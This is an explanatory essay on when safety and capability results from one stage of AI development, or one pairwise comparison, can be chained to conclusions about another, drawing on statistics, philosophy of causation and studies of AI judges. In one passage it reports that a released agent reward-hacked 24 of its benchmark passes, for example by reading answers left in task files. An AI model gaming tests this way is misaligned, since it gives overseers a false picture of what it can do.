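# Chaining evaluation results across the stages of AI development: when an indirect conclusion holds

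## What it means to chain evaluation results

Developers evaluate an AI model several times while they build it, each time giving it a set of tests and recording the results. For example, a company building an assistant for a bank might test the model after fine-tuning, again after reinforcement learning, and a third time inside the bank's app. One team compares the first version with the second and finds that the second mostly stays safe on the requests where the first stayed safe. Another team compares the second version with the app and finds the same pattern. Nobody compares the first version with the app. The bank's auditor then asks whether the long, careful safety test that the company ran right after fine-tuning is still evidence that the app customers now use is safe.

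If the company answers from the two comparisons it has, it makes a chained inference, a conclusion about two ends of a chain that nobody compared directly, based on the links between them. A link is a relation that someone measured directly, either between neighbouring stages of one model or between two different systems. The inference relies on the relation being transitive, meaning that if it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Heavier than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not, and neither is "mostly stays safe where the earlier version stayed safe", even though it sounds transitive.

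A, B and C stand for the outcomes at an earlier, a middle and a later stage, and X, Y and Z stand for three different systems.

### The stages, and what a result is

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. The developer trains a model to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but follows instructions badly. Supervised fine-tuning trains that model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training uses the same two techniques to teach the model what to refuse, and developers often fold it into the other stages. The deployment set-up is everything the developer then puts around the model, such as standing instructions, filters and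 tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface and web access.

Each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) that the previous stage produced, which is the best intuitive reason to expect results to carry forward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, compares that stage to sculpting because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce attempts the model never makes. So something of A survives into C, but the claim that a particular test result survives is much stronger.

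The order of the stages also varies, and anyone judging a chain should check it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open language models. For the largest one, the team trained five separate experts by reinforcement learning, merged them into a single model, and then did the last supervised fine-tuning. The team tested the merged model before this fine-tuning and aimed the fine-tuning at the weaknesses it found, so the measurement at B influenced what C would be.

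An evaluation result can be a pass or fail for each test item, a score, or a win rate. Per-item results are the most detailed, and a score summarizes them. For example, the released K2-Horizon model made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, and passed 500 of the 712 trials, for a score of 70.2%. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Scores and win rates are easier to report, but they don't show which items a model passed, and some chains depend on that information.

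Every result also belongs to a model together with its harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget with which the evaluator runs it. Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one test of reproducing research when the team at Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps), replaced its own harness with one built on Claude Code. Correcting some grading errors also helped, and the team declared the test solved. In robotics, *vla-eval* (2026) describes single undocumented settings that shift results by tens of percentage points. If two teams measure version B in different harnesses, their results may have no system in common to link them.

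### Four kinds of chained inference

The bank's auditor wants to use a test run after fine-tuning to predict how the model will behave with customers. The reasoning is that safe behaviour after fine-tuning predicts safe behaviour after reinforcement learning, which predicts safe behaviour in the app. This works if behaviour after reinforcement learning already reflects everything about behaviour after fine-tuning that bears on behaviour in the app, an assumption that statisticians call the Markov condition. It also needs a measured link into deployment, which is often the weakest link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

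A ranking is a different sort of conclusion. Suppose judges prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in most comparisons, and Y to Z in most comparisons, so a buyer concludes that X is better than Z. The buyer assumes that a single order of strength explains all the wins, but win rates can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Scores from the same test in the same harness can't be circular, because numbers always have an order, but if all three systems have such scores, the buyer can compare X and Z directly and doesn't need a chain.

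Sometimes an evaluator finds the size of a difference by adding up measured steps. On Terminal-Bench, the *K2-Horizon* model passed 37.8% of trials at the end of mid-training (a late phase of pretraining on more selective data), 46.1% after reinforcement learning and 70.2% at release. The two steps, 8.3 and 24.1 points, add up to 32.4, the difference between the first and last scores. This works because the same 46.1 appears in both steps and cancels. If the team had measured the second step with other tasks or another harness, the two middle scores would differ and not cancel, so the sum would not be the total difference on either test.

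A reader could make this kind of mistake with figures from the same report. The team had a second model review the released version's 500 passes, and it flagged 24 as reward hacking, such as reading an answer that someone had left in the task's files. Counting those 24 as failures lowers the 70.2% to 66.9%. The 37.8% has had no such correction, so subtracting it from 66.9% to get a gain of 29.1 points would mix two measures.

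Claims of sameness look like the safest of the four, and I would put them among the riskiest.

If a developer ships five updates and checks each against the previous version with a non-inferiority margin of two points, a loss of up to two points still counts as "no worse". Every update can pass and the fifth can still score ten points below the original, because "at most two points worse" is not transitive, unlike exact equality. To conclude that the last version is as good as the first, the developer has to assume that the small losses do not accumulate across updates.

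Two versions of a model can also score the same on one measure and differ on another. For example, both can score 50% on a test while passing opposite halves of it. *K2-Horizon* reports that the agent got stuck repeatedly sending interrupt commands in 12.9% of trials before reinforcement learning and 11.6% after it. Within those loops, however, the share of turns that exactly repeated the previous turn's commands fell from 61.8% to 0.3%. The final fine-tuning, which included examples of an agent simply waiting for a stalled terminal, then brought the loops below 1%. Anyone who had taken the similar loop rates before and after reinforcement learning as a sign of a lasting trait would have been wrong about the released model.

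### Why certain rules chain and tendencies need not

Suppose that after reinforcement learning the model safely handles every request that the fine-tuned model handles safely, and that the app safely handles every request that the model handles safely after reinforcement learning. Then the app safely handles every request that the fine-tuned model does. This follows by logic, since if every A is B and every B is C, then every A is C, so no data about the fine-tuned model and the app could overturn it. *A Transitivity Heuristic of Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (von Sydow, Meder and Hagmayer, 2009) traces the pattern to Aristotle and contrasts it with links that hold only as tendencies.

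Replace "every" with "most" and the guarantee goes. Here are twelve invented requests to the bank's assistant:

| Number of requests | A: after fine-tuning | B: after reinforcement learning | C: in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 1 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The fine-tuned model handles four requests safely, and three of them stay safe after reinforcement learning. After that training, the model handles seven requests safely in total, and four of those stay safe in the app. Most of the safe requests stay safe at each step, yet the app fails on all four that the fine-tuned model handled safely.

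Ordinary changes can produce such a table. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the model to refuse blunt requests for other people's account data, and reinforcement learning taught it to refuse crafty ones. The bank then adds a standing instruction to help anyone who asks plainly about an account. The model now grants the blunt requests but still refuses the crafty ones. "Safe at B" covers both kinds of request, and the early test happens to pick out the blunt ones, which become unsafe in the app.

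If "most" seems too weak, a link can instead be defined as A raising the chance of B. The table meets this stricter standard too. Requests that were safe at A are safe at B in three cases out of four, compared with four out of eight for the others. Requests that were safe at B are safe at C in four cases out of seven, compared with none of the others. Yet the relation between A and C is negative: none of the four requests that were safe at A are safe at C, compared with four of the other eight. Von Sydow and colleagues give another example in which two positive links accompany a negative relation between the first and last stages.

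Higher percentages do not remove the problem. Suppose the fine-tuned model handles 100 requests safely, and 99 of them stay safe after reinforcement learning. Suppose also that the model at that later stage handles 9,900 requests safely in total, and 9,801 of them stay safe in the app. Both links are now at 99%, but the 99 requests that become unsafe in the app can be the same 99 that the model handled safely both before and after reinforcement learning.

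Counts on a shared set of items are more useful here because they give a minimum for the result. If 90 of the 100 early successes are still safe at B, and the app breaks only 5 of all the requests that were safe at B, then at least 85 of the 100 are still safe in the app, whatever the pattern of failures. Others can work out this minimum if the evaluator publishes item-by-item results, but not from two percentages alone.

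Many tendencies do chain. Von Sydow and colleagues mention smoking, which makes tar in the lungs more likely, which in turn makes lung cancer more likely. The step from smoking to cancer seems sound because we know how the parts connect, and the two percentages do not contain that knowledge.

### Why evaluators chain at all

Comparing the two ends of a chain directly would avoid the need for an indirect conclusion, but this is often impossible or too expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind Princeton's leaderboard, reports that 21,730 agent runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks (published test sets) cost about $40,000. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, running everything eight times to get dependable numbers would raise that to roughly $320,000, and a single run of one model through GAIA,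 a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. The article also cites work on Pythia, a family of 16 small research models with 154 saved checkpoints each, where evaluating the checkpoints could cost more than pretraining did. The cost grows even faster when every version is tested head-to-head against every other, since ten versions form 45 pairs, only nine of which are neighbouring.

AI companies also retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists retirement dates on the company's own platforms of June 15, 2026 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and August 5 for Opus 4.1; Sonnet 4.5 is due to follow on November 30. Requests to a retired model fail, so a customer who kept no results from Sonnet 4 can no longer compare it on those platforms with Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's recommended replacement. Anthropic lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the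 downsides of retiring models. OpenAI also stops accepting requests to a model through its standard interface after the shutdown date. For the August 2025 version of GPT-5, that date is December 11, 2026, according to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Clarification needed*.

These withdrawals limit outsiders more than developers. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could still compare them directly with new ones. Lack of access is mostly not a good reason for a developer to chain results, though cost may be.

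Finally, the tests change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. The leading models then score too close to full marks for the test to tell them apart. Evaluators move on to harder tests, and an old model and a new one may have no test in common. In some fields, models never shared many tests. Of the more than 509 robotics models that *vla-eval* covers, 81% have results on only one benchmark. Princeton's leaderboard has paused adding new models, so the newest systems can't be compared directly there either.

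Ho and colleagues responded by chaining on a large scale. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and fitted a statistical model that places every AI model and every benchmark on one scale. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can then be compared through others that were. The method assumes that a single number can capture a model's capability, which the researchers say is "of course not the case" but adopt for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The comparison between two such models therefore depends partly on which benchmarks connect them.

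## Predicting across stages: when the links can be multiplied

The assistant refused some harmful prompts right after fine-tuning, and the bank's auditor wants to know what share of them the assistant will still refuse in the app. The company has a summary of each of the two links. A short formula combines the two summaries into an answer, which is correct if the Markov condition holds.

Let A mean that the model refused a prompt after fine-tuning, B that it refused the prompt after reinforcement learning, and C that it refused the prompt in the app. Prompts refused after fine-tuning are called early refusals, and P(C|A), the probability of C given A, is the share of them that the model also refused in the app.

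### The formula and the step that needs an assumption

Every early refusal either stayed a refusal at B or did not, so the auditor can split them into two groups and add up what happens to each:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A and not B)

This is true of any data. The company can't fill it in, though, because P(C|A and B) concerns prompts that the model refused at both earlier stages, and neither summary has data on the same prompts across all three stages. The company has only P(C|B), which covers all prompts the model refused at B, whether or not it refused them at A.

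The Markov condition allows the company to use one in place of the other. If A tells nothing more about C once B is known, then P(C|A and B) equals P(C|B), and P(C|A and not B) equals P(C|not B). Substituting both gives the formula that von Sydow and colleagues state for causal chains:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|not B)

Suppose the model at B refuses 75% of the early refusals and 25% of the other prompts, and the app refuses 75% of what the model refused at B and 25% of the rest. The predicted refusal rate in the app for the early refusals is 62.5%. This includes about 56% (75% of 75%) that are refused both at B and in the app, and about 6% (25% of 25%) that are refused in the app but not at B. Multiplying 75% by 75% counts only the first group. A company that reports only how many refusals remain after each step omits the app's refusal rate for prompts the model did not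 refuse at B, which the formula needs.

For prompts that were not early refusals, the same calculation gives 37.5%. The predicted gap is therefore 25 points, and each link has a gap of 50 points, with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This always works for outcomes with two values. Since P(not B|A) is 1 − P(B|A), the formula can be rewritten as P(C|not B) + P(B|A) × [P(C|B) − P(C|not B)]. Writing the same thing for "not A" and subtracting removes the first term and leaves:

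P(C|A) − P(C|not A) = [P(B|A) − P(B|not A)] × [P(C|B) − P(C|not B)]

So we should multiply the differences that each link makes. *Betting on Transitivity in an Economic Setting* (Hebbelmann and von Sydow, 2014) gives this rule for chains of any length. Under this rule, long chains weaken quickly. A model that goes through five stages has four links, and if each makes a difference of 0.8, the first stage makes a difference of 0.41 to the last. If each link makes a difference of 0.5, the result is 0.06, and the early test is almost useless as a predictor even though every assumption holds.

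The two links also have to be measured on the same kind of prompt. If one team measured the first link on subtle requests and another measured the second on crude ones, the second team's P(C|B) may be wrong for the first team's prompts.

### Four hundred prompts that defeat the formula

This example uses 400 harmful prompts. The prompts and the story are made up, but the link strengths are the ones von Sydow and colleagues used in experiments on human judgement.

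| | A and C | A, not C | C, not A | Neither A nor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at B | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Answered at B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 200 prompts the model refused early, it refused 150 again at B (75%). It refused 50 of the other 200 at B (25%). The second link has the same strengths, so the chain predicts that the app will refuse 62.5% of the prompts refused early. In the table, the app refuses 100 of those 200 prompts (50%) and also 50% of the others, so the early result doesn't help predict the later one.

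Suppose half of the prompts contain an alarming word, such as "poison", and half would lead to grave harm if the model answered. The two features are unrelated, so there are 100 prompts of each combination. The fine-tuned model refuses any prompt with an alarming word, and the app's filter blocks any prompt that would lead to grave harm. The model in between refuses every prompt that has both features, half of those that have one, and none that have neither. Neighbouring stages stop many of the same prompts, but the first and last stages respond to different features. Von Sydow and colleagues built their material this way, using drawings of microbes that varied in shade and size. They rotated the dividing line between the two categories at each phase until it was at right angles to its original position.

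The violation appears when B is held fixed. Among the 200 prompts that the model refused at B, the app refuses 67% of those refused early and 100% of the others. Among the 200 that the model answered at B, the app refuses none of those refused early and 33% of the others. In both groups, the app refuses a smaller share of the prompts that were refused early, which cancels the increase in app refusals that came through B.

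The company could not have seen any of this from its two summaries, but counts on shared prompts again give a minimum. The app must refuse at least 100 of the early refusals, which is the worst case shown in the invented table. A and C could also be the same 200 prompts, so the app refuses between 50% and 100% of the early refusals. Without the Markov condition, there is no reason to pick 62.5% from that range.

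In longer chains, the first event can even lower the chance of the last, although each event raises the chance of the next. Hebbelmann and von Sydow describe four events in a row, each of which raises the chance of the next by 50 points. The product rule predicts that the first event raises the chance of the fourth by 12.5 points, but in their data the first event lowers it by 50 points. One can build such data by dividing the prompts into eight equal slices of a pie. The model refuses four neighbouring slices at each stage, and this block shifts by one slice at every new stage. Refusals at consecutive stages then share three of their four slices, while those at the first and fourth stages share only one. A fifth stage would refuse exactly the prompts that the first one answered. A model whose refusals shift steadily in one direction would show this pattern, with equally strong links between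 consecutive stages.

### When the middle result has more than two values

Evaluators often grade a response instead of just passing or failing it. With three or more grades at B, the Markov condition is no longer enough to turn two positive links into a positive whole. In this invented example, the model's response at B gets a safety grade of low, medium or high:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
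| Early refusals with this grade at B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Other prompts with this grade at B | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of this grade that the app refuses | 30% | 30% | 90% |

The app's behaviour depends only on the grade, so the Markov condition holds by construction. Early refusals get better grades on average, and better grades go with more refusals in the app, so both links look positive. But the app refuses 42% of the early refusals and 42% of the other prompts. In each group, 80 of every 100 prompts have low or medium grades, and the app refuses 30% of those and 90% of the other 20. The two rates are equal because an early refusal only moves prompts from low to medium, and the app treats those two grades alike.

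The calculation that gave 42% correctly uses the same formula as before, with one term for each grade. Reasoning from two positive averages instead would be a mistake. An evaluator who expects others to chain a graded result should publish the share of prompts at each grade, because the average grade isn't enough for this calculation.

Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014), in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, study this problem with medicine in mind. They open with a drug that corrects irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death, and ask what we would need to know to conclude that the drug prevents sudden death. They reprint a table from 1963, much like the one above, in which two real links and a valid Markov condition produce no association between the ends. They also construct a case in which both links are positive but the association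 between the ends is negative. In terms of grades, every early refusal gets a medium at B, while 60% of the other prompts get a low and 40% get a high. If the grades are scored 0, 1 and 2, the early refusals have the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8. But if the app refuses 10% of the lows and mediums and 90% of the highs, it refuses only 10% of the early refusals and 42% of the rest.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the end-to-end relation can't be negative if the Markov condition holds and two further requirements are met. A better grade at B must never go with fewer refusals at C, and early refusals must be at least as likely as other prompts to reach *every* grade or better. The reversal breaks the second requirement, because early refusals are more likely to reach medium but less likely to reach high. My table above meets both requirements, which is why its result is zero rather than negative.

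Some graded data meets the second requirement automatically. Suppose the grade is the number of successes in eight independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. Jiang and colleagues show that for such counts, and for bell-shaped scores with a constant spread, a higher average implies a shift at every level. But real tasks differ in difficulty, so counts pooled over many tasks usually don't have this form.

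They also show that the product rule, which multiplies the slopes of the two links, still holds if the average of C rises in a straight line with the grade at B. If the last row of the table were 30%, 60% and 90%, each grade would add 30 points. Early refusals are 0.4 of a grade better on average, so the rule would predict a difference of 12 points. The full calculation gives the same difference, 60% against 48%. Two points always lie on a straight line, so when B has only two values, the rule requires only the Markov condition.

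### Multiplying correlations

Many reports give a correlation between scores at two stages, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. With three stages, if the Markov condition holds and the relations are linear, the correlation between the first and last stages is the product of the correlations for the two links, r1 × r2. For example, two correlations of 0.7 give 0.49.

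Without the condition, the end-to-end correlation can lie anywhere in this range:

r1 × r2 ± √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²))

If two links each have a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the ends can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.0. Two correlations that most people would call strong are therefore compatible with either no relation between the ends or a perfect one.

Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, gives the geometry behind this. Each set of scores can be drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two sets equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the arrows for A and C are each 45 degrees from the arrow for B (a correlation of about 0.71), they may point the same way or be at right angles to each other. In Cook's formula, the cosine of the third angle is the product of the two known cosines, plus the product of their sines times a number between −1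 and 1. That number is the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between A and C after removing what B accounts for. Setting it to zero gives the simple product, and setting it to −1 or 1 gives the two ends of the range. *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) derives the same bound algebraically, using the fact that the determinant of a correlation matrix cannot be negative.

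When both links have the same strength, the range looks like this:

| Each link | Product under the Markov condition | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

For two positive links, the lowest value is above zero only if r1 × r2 is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling gives r1² + r2² > 1, the rule that R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* states for the sign of the unknown correlation. One strong link can make up for a weaker one. Links of 0.9 and 0.5 just meet this condition, and the end-to-end correlation is then at least 0.07. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, look for links strong enough to guarantee a chosen correlation, for people who combine findings from separate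 studies. By the formula above, guaranteeing an end-to-end correlation of 0.5 requires two links of 0.87, and guaranteeing 0.8 requires two of 0.95.

Such failures occur in ordinary data. A column on the Good Morning America website retells an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in the *American Statistician* in 2001. Among New York Yankees batters, triples correlated positively with base hits, and base hits with home runs, but triples did not correlate positively with home runs. Triples and home runs both count toward the base-hit total. A comment on the LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive?* gives the general rule that correlation often passes through a variable that lies between two others or causes both, but not through one that both affect.

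An overall benchmark score can be a total of this kind. If the score at B averages coding and refusals, an early coding test and a later refusal test may each correlate well with it even if they are uncorrelated with each other.

### Whether the condition has to hold

Data can violate the Markov condition, as the 400 prompts do, but philosophers have argued about whether any violation remains once the causes are properly described.

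Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that the causal Markov condition is implicit in the view that causes are things one can use to manipulate their effects, and that nobody can give up one without the other. Their argument relies on modularity, roughly the idea that each effect comes about by its own mechanism, so that one could in principle interfere with that mechanism without changing the other effects.

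Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies with the example of a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which pushes up the rack and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster works as designed, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. She adds that if every effect needed a separate cause, it would seem impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse. She thinks causal systems differ, and that people should look for evidence that a method suits a particular system before relying on it.

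In a commentary later reprinted as a book chapter, *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, Cartwright (2007) accepts Hausman and Woodward's thesis about how to test causal laws but rejects their thesis about modularity. In reply, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede that she exposed gaps in their argument and rebuild it. They also doubt her claim that the causal Markov condition typically fails when a cause acts probabilistically and produces by-products. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still calls their proof invalid.

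Much of this matters less to evaluators than one might expect. Schurz (2016), in *Interactive Causes*, splits the condition into three independent principles and finds that the major counterexample, random decay, violates only the principle that two effects of a common cause are unrelated once the cause is known. A chain instead needs its middle to block the path between its ends.

The two sides nearly agree on the point that does matter. Hebbelmann and von Sydow note that even strict defenders, including Hausman and Woodward, grant that the condition can fail for the categories people use, for instance when a category mixes subclasses that behave differently. "Refused" is such a category. Evaluators can't avoid the problem by looking at single prompts, because a single prompt was either refused or not, and a prediction about new prompts has to be about a kind of prompt. Von Sydow and colleagues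 answer the same objection this way, and I think they are right.

### What breaks the condition in AI development

The Markov condition is quite plausible for checkpoints. If two identical checkpoints go through identical further training and end up in identical apps, it makes no difference how each came about. But evaluators chain test results, and a result such as "refused" or "71%" leaves out almost everything that the weights contain. Anything the result at B leaves out can connect A to C even when that result is known.

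Pass/fail labels can break the condition even when it held exactly for the original grades, as it did in the three-grade example. Suppose the evaluator now reports only whether a response reached at least medium. Among the responses that pass, the app refuses 45% of the early refusals and 60% of the others, because the early refusals that pass are mostly medium while half of the others are high. So A helps predict C even when this cruder B is known. If half of all the prompts are early refusals, the chain now predicts that the app will refuse 46% of them and 38% of the rest, but the true rate is 42% for both. The chain would have been exactly right if the evaluator had put the cutoff between medium and high. Usually nobody knows in advance which cutoff will matter at the next stage.

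Training history can also have effects that don't show at B but matter later. This happened with the blunt and crafty requests to the bank's assistant, where the bank's instruction undid the refusals the model had learned first. If an instruction undid the newer refusals instead, the early test would predict the app's behavior better than the chain suggests.

When test items leak into training, the error can go in either direction. A model that memorized the right responses to some prompts during fine-tuning may refuse them both at A and in the app. If the team at B used reworded versions, the results at A and C agree for a reason that B does not capture. The developer may instead collect the prompts that the model wrongly answered at A and train on them shortly before release. Among prompts with the same result at B, the model then refuses those it answered at A more often in the app than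 those it refused at A, as in the 400-prompt table.

Finally, A and C may share a cause. The company might use the same automatic grader for the first and last tests and human graders for the middle one, so that the grader's quirks affect both the first and last results. Or some prompts may be harder to refuse than others at every stage. Suppose each of three test results correlates at 0.7 with this difficulty and the results are otherwise unrelated. Any two results then correlate at 0.49, but multiplying the two links predicts a correlation of only 0.24 between the first and last. The post *When is correlation transitive?* recommends treating a higher correlation than the chain predicts as some evidence of a hidden factor behind all three variables.

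The chain is too pessimistic in this last case, but it was too optimistic with the 400 prompts. The two links look equally sound in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to know which way a chain errs needs results for the same prompts at all three stages. A statistical test on those results can check the condition directly.

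## Ranking systems that were not compared directly

A buyer has to choose between chatbots X and Z. Judges preferred X's answers to Y's 70% of the time, and Y's to Z's 60% of the time, but nobody has compared X with Z directly. The conclusion the buyer can draw about X and Z depends on how consistent the win rates are across pairs of chatbots.

Statisticians distinguish three grades of good behaviour under the name stochastic transitivity. Each one applies when X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time:

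- Weak: X beats Z at least half the time.
- Moderate: X beats Z at least as often as the smaller of the two known win rates.
- Strong: X beats Z at least as often as the larger of the two.

In the buyer's case, the three forms imply that X's win rate over Z is at least 50%, 60% and 70%, respectively. The weak form is enough to decide which chatbot to buy. None sets an upper limit, so even the strong form allows any win rate from 70% to 100%.

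### One strength number for each system

The Bradley–Terry model narrows this range to a single figure. It gives each system a strength s and derives every win rate from the difference between two strengths:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y))

The odds that X beats Y are then e raised to the power s_X − s_Y. Odds along a chain multiply, because Y's strength cancels when s_X − s_Y and s_Y − s_Z are added. A win rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 60% means odds of 1.5. Their product is 3.5, so X should beat Z in 3.5 out of every 4.5 comparisons, or about 78%. On the log-odds scale, the same calculation is 0.85 + 0.41 ≈ 1.25.

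Bradley–Terry win rates always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the sum of two non-negative gaps in strength is at least as large as either gap. The model also predicts specific win rates, so if X beat Z 72% or 95% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity would still hold but the model would be wrong. With 20 systems, it must fit 190 win rates using only 19 gaps in strength.

The exact shape of the curve matters less. Thurstone's older model also uses differences between strengths but assumes a bell curve, and it too predicts 78% here.

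### A cycle with no mistakes in it

Suppose that the judges never err and that a third of the buyer's requests are about coding, a third about writing and a third about mathematics. The scores below are invented, and within each family the system with the higher score wins every comparison:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Writing | 40 | 80 | 66 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 75 | 90 |
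| Average | 70 | 75 | 72 |

X beats Y on coding and mathematics, Y beats Z on coding and writing, and Z beats X on writing and mathematics. Each winner's overall win rate is 67%, so even weak stochastic transitivity fails. A buyer who knew only the first two win rates would multiply their odds (2 × 2 = 4) and expect X to beat Z 80% of the time, but X beats Z only 33% of the time. More comparisons of X with Y and Y with Z would not correct this estimate, because those two win rates are already exact.

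Average scores on one fixed test set always give an order. Here Y is first and X is last, although X beats Y on two of the three families. An average, unlike a win rate, reflects the size of each win. But the order depends on how the families are weighted. If coding made up half the test, the averages would be 75 for X, 73.75 for Y and 69 for Z, and X would move from last to first.

If every pair of systems has been compared and each comparison has a winner, the number of three-system cycles can be calculated from the win counts alone. In any group of three that doesn't form a cycle, exactly one system beats both of the others. A system with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 groups. Subtracting the sum of these values from the total number of groups of three gives the number of cycles. For example, if five systems have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, there are 10 groups of three. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9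 of them, one system beats both of the others, so there is one cycle, among the three systems with 2 wins each.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues recommend this count as an easy check on AI judges in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026). They use the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible. Five systems can form at most five cycles, so the example, which has one, scores 0.8. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would, on average, produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three.

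A ranking with a high coefficient can still be wrong, and may not even be repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge who draws a random order before each run and then sticks to it never produces a cycle. They had three AI models rank people waiting for housing help and patients in emergency departments. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one run to the next.

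### What Xu and colleagues found in AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses an AI judge to compare each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. It does not compare the chatbots with each other, so its ranking of any two is inferred by chaining their separate comparisons with the baseline.

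Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether that is safe by comparing 20 models with one another on these instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger judge and GPT-3.5-Turbo the weaker one. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its four preferences.

They measured non-transitivity in two ways. The first is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts about three models contradict each other. The second is how far the preferences are from the Bradley–Terry model. To calculate this, they predicted each pair's win rate from the other two pairs, as the buyer did, and averaged the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

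The share of contradictory instructions depended on how close the models were and on what counted as a tie:

| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One well ahead, two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two close, one well behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
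| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The headline contradiction rates, roughly 4–8% for the stronger judge and 21–23% for the weaker, include ties. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and this causes many ordinary close preferences to count as contradictions. Suppose the judge prefers X to Y with 52% probability, Y to Z with 52%, and X to Z with 54%. These numbers fit the Bradley–Terry model, but under the tie rule they become two ties and a win, which counts as a contradiction. Without the tie band, contradictions fall below 3% for both judges.

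The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then looks about as consistent as the stronger one, GPT-4-Turbo, which is misleading. Its distance from the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.26 in every row, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues suspect that the weaker judge's choices look consistent because of fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle.

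Many of the contradictions come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. A judge that always prefers the answer it reads first will produce a cycle if it sees X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, regardless of their quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Showing both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by between 17% and 44%. A few remained even where order made no difference, so order is not the only cause.

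Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but raised contradictions among the three close models from 68 of the 805 instructions to 153. A checklist of criteria reduced the original 68 only to 64.

### Why the baseline changes the ranking

Contradictions on single instructions mostly cancel out in the overall win rates. With balanced order, Xu and colleagues found no outright cycle among the overall win rates of the 20 models. When they instead used one call in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

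The ranking still depended on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 resulting lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in two lists.

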